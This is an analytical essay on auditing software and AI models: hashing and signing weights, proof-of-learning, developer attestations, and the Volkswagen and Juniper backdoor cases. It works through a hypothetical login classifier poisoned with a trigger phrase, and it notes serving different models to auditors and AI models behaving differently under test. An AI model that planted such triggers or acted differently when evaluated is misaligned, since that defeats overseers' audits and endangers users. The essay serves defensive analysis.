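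Certificates also expire, normally after five years, and the entry then moves to a historical list. The programme set 21 September 2026 as the last day for all remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2. Expiry does not change a product's code, so a buyer may learn nothing new about the product from a change of status that results from the certificate's age or the replacement of a standard.

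One specialist combined these public records into a searchable dataset. In Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, he writes that they contain a great deal about what laboratories evaluated and almost nothing about whether the shipped code behaves as the evaluation assumed. He has an interest in making this point because he advises Binarly, a company that analyses executables, but his description of the list is accurate. It contains version numbers and descriptions, and buyers have to find out for themselves what is running on their machines.

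For AI systems the interval may be much shorter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and its surrounding software and because users change how they behave. It proposes that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. It also proposes that auditors review major changes, such as new releases, and monitor fast-changing parts continuously.

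This seems better than a fixed term of years, but it only works if somebody notices that an assumption has failed, which requires a reliable way to tell whether the model has changed.

### Identifying a model and its training data

Files of weights are as easy to identify as any other file. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, but its SHA-256 hash is still 32 bytes. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash changes. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so nobody can swap a file unnoticed.

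However, the hash also changes when the developer stores the weights less precisely to save memory, which companies often do before deploying a model. The compressed model behaves much like the original but not identically, so an audit of one does not automatically cover the other. Besides the weights, the product's behaviour depends on the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, on filters, and on settings such as how random the output is. An auditor would need hashes of all of these.

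A signature on the weights gives no information about their origin. For that, the developer needs a record of the data and the training. One technique is to hash every document in the training data, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. By publishing that one value, the developer commits to the entire collection without revealing it. To prove later that a certain document belonged to a collection of *N* documents, the developer hands over about

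log₂ *N*

further hashes, or 30 for a billion documents. This proves that a document was in the collection. It cannot prove that the developer trained on nothing else, which is the claim that matters for a planted function.

### Proving that weights came from a given training run

The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the results, as with a reproducible build. Cost rules this out for the largest models. There is also a technical obstacle, because computers round off the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format,

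(1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ = 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) = 1.

Processors that train models add up many numbers at once in an order that varies. This causes small differences that grow over many steps, so repeating the training can produce different weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) showed that this problem can be solved on a small scale. Their training program calculated more precisely than necessary, rounded the results, and logged those close to a rounding boundary so that the second run would round them the same way. Different types of graphics processor then produced exactly the same weights, for models with up to 117 million weights.

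Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, avoid repeating the entire run. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the order of the data and the settings. A verifier picks some intervals, loads the saved weights, repeats the training steps, and checks that she ends up close to the next saved weights. If *W* is the saved result and *W*′ is hers, she accepts the interval when

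‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ *δ*,

where the left side measures the distance between the two sets of weights and *δ* allows for rounding. That tolerance gives a forger room, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) constructed false records that passed at much less than the cost of real training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added a check that relies on a model doing slightly better on examples it has just seen. If the developer claims to have trained the model on certain documents at a certain point, the weights saved just after that point should do slightly better on those documents. Their procedures caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning, but the verifier has to see the data and the saved weights, which companies guard closely.

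Repeating a few randomly chosen intervals of a training run will probably miss a small planted function. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and somebody slipped poisoned examples into one of them. A verifier who repeats ten intervals at random spends 1 per cent of the original cost and has a 1 per cent chance of repeating the poisoned one. If the run cost $100 million, the check would cost $1 million. It would also need considerable storage, since 1,000 copies of a 140-gigabyte model take up 140 terabytes. If the developer lists the poisoned examples in the record, every interval will pass.

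A zero-knowledge proof can avoid both the sampling and the disclosure, because it lets a verifier check that someone did a calculation correctly without seeing the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this to the training of an image model with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but the developer needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

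### Is the served model the audited one?

Most people use large models by sending text to a company's servers and receiving text back. They never have a copy of the weights, so they cannot compute a hash of them.

One option is to compare behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, and tested statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, their test typically detected an altered model 77 per cent of the time. They applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's openly published Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's own weights. The companies may have changed the model for ordinary reasons, such as compressing it to cut costs.

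This method is good at finding general changes, but a model with a planted function answers ordinary prompts normally, so it could pass. A dishonest company might also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the audited model.

Special hardware offers stronger evidence. Some processors can hash the software and weights they load and sign the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can compare that hash with the one in the audit before sending any text. She must trust the manufacturer, and the processor must resist tampering by its owner, which may be the company under examination. In October 2025 researchers reported extracting signing keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a company running its own servers has.

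Zero-knowledge proofs can also link an individual answer to a particular set of weights. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. That is practical for an occasional spot check but not for every conversation.

### What a perfect record would leave open

If all of this worked, and a buyer could follow an unbroken record from the training data to the model she uses, she would know that the auditor had examined the same model, but not whether the auditor had missed something. Flaws in Infineon's chips went undetected for years. They were in the products that the laboratories had examined, and did not come from a swapped file or a dishonest build.

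A perfect record for ordinary software at least leads back to source code that somebody can read, while one for a model leads back to a mass of data and a training program. If someone had added the false runway photographs with yellow vans, the record would list each one with its correct hash, and nothing in it would mark them as false.

The record becomes more useful once somebody has found a hidden function by other means. After Freund's discovery, administrators could quickly check version numbers to see whether they had an affected copy of xz. A comparable record for models would show which products contain a poisoned set of weights, which later models developers built from it, and where to start looking in the training data.

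## What does a developer's signed declaration establish?

Few buyers can rebuild a product or read its source code, so many rely on a signed statement from the developer. The statement may describe the developer's process ("we log every change to our source code"), the product's contents ("the product includes version 5.4 of this compression library"), or the product's behaviour ("no password bypasses the login").

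| Subject | Who could check it | What an honest signer may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Process | An auditor with access to the developer's staff and records | Whether staff follow the rules when nobody is looking |
| Contents | Anyone able to analyse the executable, though source code and build records help | What suppliers put inside the components they deliver |
| Behaviour | Anyone with the product, for a function that should be there; nobody completely, for the absence of others | Accidental flaws, and functions that an employee or intruder hid |

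In the United States, a wilfully false statement to the federal government can be a crime whatever its subject. If a company used the statement to obtain public money, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times what the government lost. The Act covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies, so a company that never asks its engineers whether the statement is true may still be liable. Private buyers generally have to rely on their contract or on ordinary fraud law.

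What a declaration covers affects how easily someone can prove it false. A tester can demonstrate a hidden password and an analyst can point to an unlisted library, but a careless development process may leave no trace in the product. Even with proof that the declaration was false, a prosecutor would have to show what the signer knew.

### The American attestation form

In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had added a backdoor to network software from the American company SolarWinds while the company was building it. Customers, including federal agencies, installed the compromised software. The government later required its software suppliers to sign a standard form about their development practices. *Software De-Simplified*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this requirement as a response to the SolarWinds attack and smaller ones.

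The form is in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The signer declares that the company:

- develops and builds the software in secure environments, with measures such as separate systems, multi-factor login and continuous monitoring;
- makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy;
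- keeps records of where its own code and other companies' components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible"; and
- checks for vulnerabilities with automated tools before each release, has a process for dealing with those it finds, and accepts reports from outsiders.

All four statements are about process, and none concerns undocumented functions. A chief executive who knew about a master password could arguably sign without saying anything false, because she would be declaring that the company has a process for dealing with vulnerabilities, not that it has removed this one.

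The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company must sign the declaration. Earlier drafts of the form allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*, an industry coalition objected that this would burden large suppliers with many products. After the change, the signer may be closer to the people who know the product, but top management can also more easily avoid asking about it.

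The signer attests only "to the best of my knowledge" and only for code that the company wrote, although the company must also say that it manages the risks of using third-party components. One form can cover everything a company makes and stays binding for future versions until the company reports that its practices have changed, so an agency could be relying on a signature older than most of the code it is running.

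A company could instead submit a report from an approved outside assessor, and then nobody at the company had to sign. The report would give an agency independent evidence, but it would cover the same development practices as the declaration. An assessor could confirm that programmers use multi-factor login without reading any of their code.

### The end of the requirement

In January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of the attestations against supporting evidence. President Trump removed that part of the order in June 2025, but developers still had to sign the attestations.

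The signatures became optional on 23 January 2026, when the director of the White House budget office rescinded the two memoranda that had made them compulsory. His new memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calls the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must now set its own policy according to its risks. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) that agencies may still use the form. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, expects more uncertainty for suppliers because each agency may now make different demands (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

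Vought's memorandum gives no figures for the burden. CISA had estimated that the form takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, not counting any changes to how a company works. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that SAFECode, the software industry group he directs, did not find the form especially burdensome. The group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidance. Lipner adds that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet that guidance anyway. If he is right, the form was a small burden for good suppliers but gave their customers little information, and most of its value lay in pressing other suppliers to improve.

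It is fairer to criticize a signed declaration as unproven. If no one checks it, an agency cannot tell a careful supplier from one that signed without looking.

### A supplier's own list of tests

Some companies publish more specific declarations. Oracle's *Security Certificate Declaration*, part of the documentation for one of its products, lists four kinds of test with the date each was finished:

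| Test | Completed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of the source code | 31 July 2025 | All critical findings addressed |
| Dynamic analysis, including fuzzing | 6 June 2025 | All critical and high findings addressed |
| Scan for known vulnerabilities in third-party components | 29 May 2025 | All critical and high findings addressed |
| Scan of the finished packages for known malware | 11 November 2025 | No findings |

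This is more useful than the American form because it covers a particular product and reports results, but it does not address undocumented functions. The malware scan is the most relevant test, but it looks for known malware and would miss a new master password. Static analysis might flag a fixed password in the login code if the tool had a rule for it. A customer cannot tell whether the tool had such a rule, or what happened to findings that Oracle rated below critical.

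Oracle scanned the finished packages more than three months after the static analysis ended. If programmers changed the code in between, the declaration does not establish that anyone analysed the changes.

The declaration briefly summarizes ordinary security testing, so "no findings" does not mean that the product does nothing undocumented. None of this suggests that Oracle hid anything or tested badly.

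### Lists of components

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a declaration of the components in a program. It usually gives each one's name, version and supplier, and shows which components depend on which others. Vought's memorandum lets agencies write contracts that require an up-to-date SBOM on request. If such a contract covers a cloud service, he tells the agency to ask for a list of what is running in production. That makes sense because customers of a cloud service have no executable to analyse and depend more heavily on the supplier's word.

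Customers who have the executable can partly check the SBOM, since many libraries contain recognisable text or patterns of code. They may miss a library that the compiler has rearranged or a programmer has copied in fragments. The supplier may miss these too, and it may not know what is inside a component that it bought as a finished file. An incomplete SBOM is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, though it could still breach a contract that requires a complete one.

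An SBOM can expose a hidden function that arrives as a separate component. If a program for drawing charts includes a library for remote control of the computer, a customer has good reason to ask why. But a complete and accurate SBOM for ScreenOS would not have listed the master password, which was a few instructions in Juniper's own code. An SBOM would have listed both programs involved in the GNU remote-login server flaw, but would not have shown that together they let a stranger in.

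An SBOM would have been more useful for xz, but only after Freund had found the backdoor. A company could then have used it to find which of its products contained the affected versions.

### Volkswagen's incomplete list

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a developer leaving a planted function out of a compulsory declaration. To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and has to certify to the agency that its cars will meet the emission limits. The application also had to list every device, including software, that changed how the emission controls worked under particular conditions, and to justify any that made them less effective. Some of these devices are allowed, for instance to protect the engine from damage. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines a "defeat device", which is illegal,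 as one that bypasses, defeats or disables a required part of the emission controls.

Volkswagen's applications left out a defeat device. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, in 2006 the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits. When they realised that they could not meet the nitrogen oxide limit and also attract enough customers, they built the defeat device in software.

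In the standard laboratory emissions test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern and turned the emission controls fully on. At other times it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Repeating the test would not have revealed this, because the test itself triggered the full controls.

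The measurements that exposed the difference came from West Virginia University. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned its engineers to test three diesel cars on American roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in a later presentation by the research team, give the award for the project as about $69,000. The team put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on motorways and in the hills. Two of the cars also took the standard test in a state laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides, against a limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

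| Car | On the road | Standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills | Not tested |

The report does not name the makes, but the university's news service, WVU Today, confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two worst were Volkswagens.

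These figures showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. None of the cars had reported a fault. Thompson and colleagues suspected that part of car A's excess came from the way it cleaned its soot filter, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The regulators then questioned Volkswagen for over 18 months, and its employees used data and presentations to blame innocent technical problems. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

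During that period Volkswagen also improved the deception. Some cars had developed hardware failures, and engineers thought running too long in the test mode might be the cause. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in the road mode and switched when they detected a test. The software now also checked the steering wheel's angle to recognise the laboratory more reliably. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars as an update and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

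About 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had a defeat device. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, one of which was importing goods by means of false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and agreed to $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion.

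The EPA started screening for defeat devices within a week of publicly accusing Volkswagen. The settlement required the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

On-road testing worked well because the hidden behaviour was the car's normal behaviour, so anyone who measured the exhaust outside a laboratory was likely to see it. Researchers have a related concern about AI models that behave differently under test. A master password, by contrast, has an effect only when someone enters it, so a thousand hours of ordinary use would probably reveal nothing.

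### Juniper's mistaken assurance

Volkswagen lied in its declarations, but a company can also make a false declaration because it doesn't understand its own product. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened an encryption standard, which readers took to be Dual EC, the doubtful generator in ScreenOS. Juniper then published an article to reassure its customers, in which it mistakenly claimed that X9.31 produced the final random numbers. Juniper also said that it had generated its own version of *Q*, a critical constant in Dual EC.

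The statement about *Q* was also wrong by then because ScreenOS was already shipping with the intruder's constant, as Checkoway and colleagues point out. Juniper probably didn't know about either problem when it published the article.

Even if Juniper's own *Q* had still been in place, the assurance would have been weak. Dual EC uses two points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. Anyone who knows the number *d* for which

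*P* = *d* · *Q*

can predict the generator's output after seeing a small sample of it. As far as anyone knows publicly, calculating *d* from *P* and *Q* is impractical. But whoever chooses *Q* can start by picking *d* and work backwards. Customers therefore had to trust that nobody at Juniper had done so.

Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) describes a better way to derive the constant, by hashing a phrase in ordinary English. Outsiders could then repeat the calculation and see that the company had little opportunity to choose a *Q* with a known *d*. In this case, a developer could have replaced an unsupported promise with evidence that anyone could check, with almost no effort.

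Juniper's certification papers may not have mentioned Dual EC. NIST's *Certificate #1169*, for example, covers two of the company's firewalls under the FIPS 140-2 standard. sec-certs, a database that extracts keywords from certification documents, has an entry for them titled *NetScreen-ISG 1000 and NetScreen-ISG 2000*. The entry shows that the certified firewalls ran a version of ScreenOS 6.2, the series that introduced Dual EC, but under random number generation it lists only the general terms "PRNG" and "RNG". This is weak evidence, because automatic extraction can miss things. If the papers had named Dual EC, evaluators would have had a reason to ask about it, but they would still have had to notice that X9.31 never ran.

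### Which hidden functions a signature deters

The main arguments for requiring declarations are that they cost little and give somebody in authority a personal reason to ask questions. An executive who has to sign may order a search for forgotten accounts, and the engineers who answer her create records that an investigator could use later. The main objection is that the buyer gets no independent evidence, since a dishonest company can sign the same text as a careful one.

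The threat of penalties depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a hidden function is worth *G* to a company, exposure would cost it *F*, and the company puts the probability of exposure at *p*. If it cares only about money, the threat deters it when

*p* · *F* > *G*.

Volkswagen's penalties and settlements total about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. If its managers had foreseen that sum but put the chance of exposure at 1 per cent, the expected cost would have been only $340 per car. They may well have thought the chance was low, because the standard test could not reveal the software. On-road testing raises the chance of exposure without any change in the law, so independent checks and legal liability work much better together than either does alone.

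Declarations are probably most effective against functions that somebody in the company knows about and has no strong reason to keep, such as Cisco's developer login. An executive who had to declare that customers could change or delete every password in the product might have learned about the login before release. The American form included no statement that specific.

Signed declarations are less reliable against functions that management wants to keep secret. A signature adds a possible criminal charge and gives employees who object something concrete to report, but people at Volkswagen kept such a function secret for years while several senior managers knew about it. The expected penalty could be even lower for a function that is hard to find by testing, such as a master password.

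Declarations do little against a single dishonest employee or an outside intruder, because the person who plants the function is not the one who signs. Juniper could have signed a sincere statement in 2013 that ScreenOS contained no master password. Process requirements such as separate build systems and careful logging may help somewhat by making secret changes harder, but only if the company follows them.

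Signers don't know about accidental flaws either, and fear of punishment cannot change that. If developers are required to run automated tools, they will find some of these flaws. A promise that a product has no undocumented functions would add little, because no signer could know it was true, and the signer's lawyers would insist on adding "to the best of my knowledge".

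## What becomes of these checks when the product is a trained model?

Suppose a company uses a small neural network to screen requests for remote login. Each request states who is asking, from which device and why, and the network gives it a score between 0 and 1. The company trained the network on past requests that its security staff had marked as genuine or false. Before training, someone secretly added a few hundred invented requests to this data, all containing the phrase "seven herons left before noon" and marked as genuine. The trained network accepts any request with that phrase and otherwise works normally.

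The phrase does the same job as a master password, but nobody wrote a line of code that checks for it. An ordinary program runs the network and acts on the score:

```
score = run_model(weights, request)
if score > 0.5:
    open_session(request.name)
else:
    refuse()
```

An evaluator can and should examine this program with all the usual methods. Mattioli and colleagues point out that in industry the model is only a small part of the overall system. A master password in the rest of the system would be as easy to find as in any other software. The planted phrase, however, is in the weights. Suppose the network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and two layers of 50 neurons, which are units that each combine many numbers into one and pass the result on. Each word has a weight for every neuron in the first layer, which makes 10,000 × 50, or half a million weights. The rest of the network adds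 only a few thousand.

### The strictest software checks

Level 1 of the 1999 Russian document is a good test because it includes every check that Гостехкомиссия devised for finding undeclared capabilities. A laboratory that applied it to the classifier would get roughly these results:

| Check | Surrounding program | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete documents | Complete | The documents can describe the layers and the arithmetic, but not the rule that separates genuine requests from false ones |
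| Checksums | Correct | Correct, because the developer computed them after training |
| Redundant parts | None | No procedures to search, and many weights that the network could do without |
| Source matches executable | Match | The nearest equivalent is repeating the training, which would teach the network the phrase again |
| Links between parts | As described | Almost every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer |
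| Dangerous constructs | None | No text to search, and no catalogue of dangerous numbers |
| List of routes | Two, "accept" and "refuse" | The same arithmetic for every request |
| Critical routes | A session opens only after the score check | Every word in the request can affect the score |
| Flowchart compared with the explanatory note | Match | "Multiply, add, repeat" in both |
| Test runs | Both branches run | Nothing unexpected |

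The laboratory could truthfully report that it had found no discrepancy. Several checks at level 2 pointed to the extra branch when the hidden function was a master password in the source code, but the classifier has no extra branch.

Some of the checks could be adapted to weights, but they would be much less effective. An unneeded procedure in a program is suspicious because somebody must have written it. Trained models normally have spare weights, and developers often delete a large share of them to shrink a model with little loss of accuracy. A search for redundant weights would therefore flag thousands of them, none with a name or purpose that an evaluator could look up.

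Routes have a similar problem. We could define a route through the network as the pattern of neurons that are active for a given request. With 100 neurons there are up to

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰

such patterns, so nobody could read the list, let alone compare it with a document.

Comparing the algorithm with its description fails for a different reason. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) prefer to call neural networks "glass boxes" rather than black boxes, since anyone with the weights can reproduce every operation. But they accept that the operations interact in ways too complex for people to follow the decision as a whole. An evaluator of the classifier could reproduce by hand the calculation that gave one request a score of 0.93, but this would not give her an explanation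 she could compare with the description.

### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured how little structural coverage reveals about a network. In most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons).

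They argued for it by comparing a hypothetical program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number with an image network that mistakes a face for a car only when the face has a red nose. Random tests will almost never include either input. Tests chosen to activate more neurons should reach more of these cases.

The first results looked good. Pei and colleagues built a tool that altered test images to activate more neurons and to make similar networks give different answers. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. For example, one self-driving model steered correctly in one image but into the guardrail in a slightly darker version.

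However, the tool searched for disagreement as well as coverage, so its success doesn't show which of the two led to the errors being found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that it was more likely the deliberate search for errors, and later experiments mostly support this view.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, varying how much they prioritized neuron coverage, and counted how often the images caused errors. Higher coverage was strongly associated with finding more errors in only 2 of their 64 results, and the relationship was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. They conclude that raising coverage is a poor goal for a tester, but not that the measure is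 useless.

Stricter measures have not done much better. Sign-sign coverage, for example, is based on the MC/DC criterion in aviation and measures which combinations of active and inactive neurons in neighbouring layers have been tested. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment with 200 test sets on one image network. Sets with higher sign-sign coverage tended to contain fewer inputs that fooled the network (correlation −0.54).

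Most of this work used image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models. For each input that a model handled correctly, they made two copies with small changes, such as a misspelled word. The model still answered one copy correctly but got the other wrong. If coverage were sensitive to errors, the failing copies should have raised it noticeably more than the harmless ones, but the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is far too small to guide an evaluator.

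One of the models, BERT, reached 100 per cent neuron coverage at the lowest threshold using only inputs it handled correctly. The models are old and small by 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a current frontier model. Ren and colleagues also found that most of the measures rise when a test set becomes more varied, so a certifier could still reasonably use coverage to spot a test set whose inputs are nearly all alike.

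A certifier would also have trouble setting a pass mark. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same input covers 67 per cent of a six-neuron network with a threshold of 0, but 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75. A newer measure, NLC, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely each neuron's outputs vary and how different neurons' outputs vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the tester has tried more inputs. NLC also has no maximum, so it has no equivalent of running every statement in a program.

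These experiments used inputs that cause ordinary errors, and planted functions might behave differently. The login classifier suggests how. Let *x*₁ to *x*₅ stand for the five words of the planted phrase, with each *x* equal to 1 if the word is in the request and 0 if not. A saboteur who set the weights by hand might use a single neuron that computes

max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ − 4)

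and pushes the score to "accept" when the result is 1. That happens only if all five words are present. Ordinary tests would leave this neuron inactive, coverage would stop at 99 neurons out of 100, and an evaluator who asked about the last one would soon find the phrase.

Nothing in training favours giving the phrase its own neurons. Training may well spread it over dozens of neurons that also respond to ordinary requests, and the tests then reach 100 per cent neuron coverage without including the phrase. The mode 9 example in aviation worked the same way, because the planted function shared its code with required behaviour. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) likewise reports that faulty behaviour in rare cases can remain after neuron coverage reaches 100 per cent.

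*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that would apply even to a much better coverage measure. High coverage means that the tests have exercised many of the features the network learned, but tests from the same source as the training data may have the same gaps.

### What counts as undocumented in a model?

A general-purpose chatbot will probably turn a Welsh recipe into a limerick if asked, although no manual lists this function. By the definition that works for software, a large language model has more undocumented functions than anyone could count, and most of them are why people use it.

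The developer could avoid this problem by writing a broader description, such as "follows instructions in ordinary language". That covers the limerick, but it also covers giving a customer's address to a stranger who asks for it. Neither description separates what the buyer wants from what she would object to, because the narrow one leaves nearly everything undocumented and the broad one leaves nothing undocumented.

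The Russian definition works somewhat better because it counts only functions that could harm data, which excludes harmless ones such as writing a limerick. But a model that can summarise a report can use the same ability to summarise a confidential one for someone who isn't authorised to see it. Whether that ability is dangerous depends on who is asking and what the model can access, which the weights don't determine.

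The problem should be smaller for the classifier because it has only one task, but an error rate in its documentation could still cover a planted function. The documentation would probably include such a rate, for instance that the classifier wrongly accepts 0.5 per cent of false requests. A false request accepted because it contains the planted phrase is one of these errors, so the developer could argue that the documentation had disclosed it. But somebody can produce this error at will, unlike the others, and an error rate doesn't measure that.

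### Four substitutes for a specification

If nobody can list everything a model should do, an evaluator needs something else to check the model against. People have proposed at least four substitutes for such a list, and the planted phrase is a fair test of each.

A specification can list what a product must never do, rather than what it should do. The company might state that the classifier must never accept a request from a device that its owner has reported stolen. Accepting a stolen device because the request contains the planted phrase would then clearly be a violation, however low the classifier's error rate. The rule doesn't make the violation easier to find, because a tester who tries 10,000 requests from stolen devices without the phrase will see 10,000 refusals. Such a list is most useful when ordinary code can enforce it. Here the surrounding program could look up the device and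 refuse it before running the network, so the phrase would not help a thief.

A stated operating domain limits where the model may be used. Aviation and self-driving cars already work this way, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to general AI systems. It argues that without such a limit, the number of possible applications makes evaluation intractable. For the classifier, a domain of "requests in English of up to 50 words" would be no protection, since the phrase is five English words. A much narrower domain would be. Suppose the form offered ten standard reasons instead of a blank space, and recorded only the hour, one of five device types and one of 200 countries. There would be

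10 × 24 × 5 × 200 = 240,000

possible requests. The evaluator could try them all in minutes, and the phrase could never reach the network. This is probably the best of the four substitutes wherever it is practical, although it gives up much of the flexibility that made machine learning attractive.

Someone still has to define the domain's limits, and *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) notes that for most practical applications nobody knows them exactly beforehand. Experts usually write them by hand, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them mathematically from data. That could be more precise, but if the data included the saboteur's invented requests, the phrase would presumably fall inside the domain.

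The usual choice for large language models is a published statement of intended behaviour. Some AI companies publish long documents that say which principles their models should follow and how to weigh them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested how well such documents settle hard cases by generating over 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict and putting them to twelve leading models. It found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and too little detail to tell a good answer from a mediocre one. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. According to a summary in *Mind the Gap* (2026), these failures appeared even among models trained against the same specification.

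Vague wording can make a planted function harder to recognise. Suppose the company stated that the classifier should refuse impostors but "make reasonable exceptions for staff in difficulty". An evaluator who came across one accepted request with an odd sentence about herons might take it for a generous exception. Still, even this statement gives her grounds to question the acceptance, which a list of accuracy figures does not.

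If the training data serve as the specification, as Mattioli and colleagues suggest, the invented requests become part of the specification, just as the false runway positions did. Clean data would solve this problem but would not establish what the model does with requests unlike those in the training data.

### Same score, different behaviour

A neural network often has far more weights than training examples, so many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy *x* + *y* = 10. Training returns one of these sets more or less arbitrarily.

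In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about the same score on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. A developer can't use the score to distinguish these models, although they may behave quite differently in use.

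To show this, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. The data, code and settings were identical, and only the random seed differed, which fixes chance choices such as the starting values of the weights. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on distorted or unusual ones:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
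| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |

The spread in scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a model's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of how well it handled distorted ones. Even on ordinary images, two models with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers for 16 per cent of them.

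The same thing happened with a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The versions differed more on these images than on the standard test. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. Calibration measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often patients have the disease. A clinic that bought the new camera could get noticeably better or worse results depending on an unrecorded random number used in training.

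Something similar may happen with current systems, though the evidence is thinner. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a preprint, compared four leading models that did equally well at recognising which clinical problem was most urgent. On another task, emotional wording reduced GPT-5's score by 39 per cent but improved the results of some other models. This shows that equal scores on one test don't reliably predict how models will react to a change in wording. It isn't underspecification in the strict sense, because the models came from different companies and had different training.

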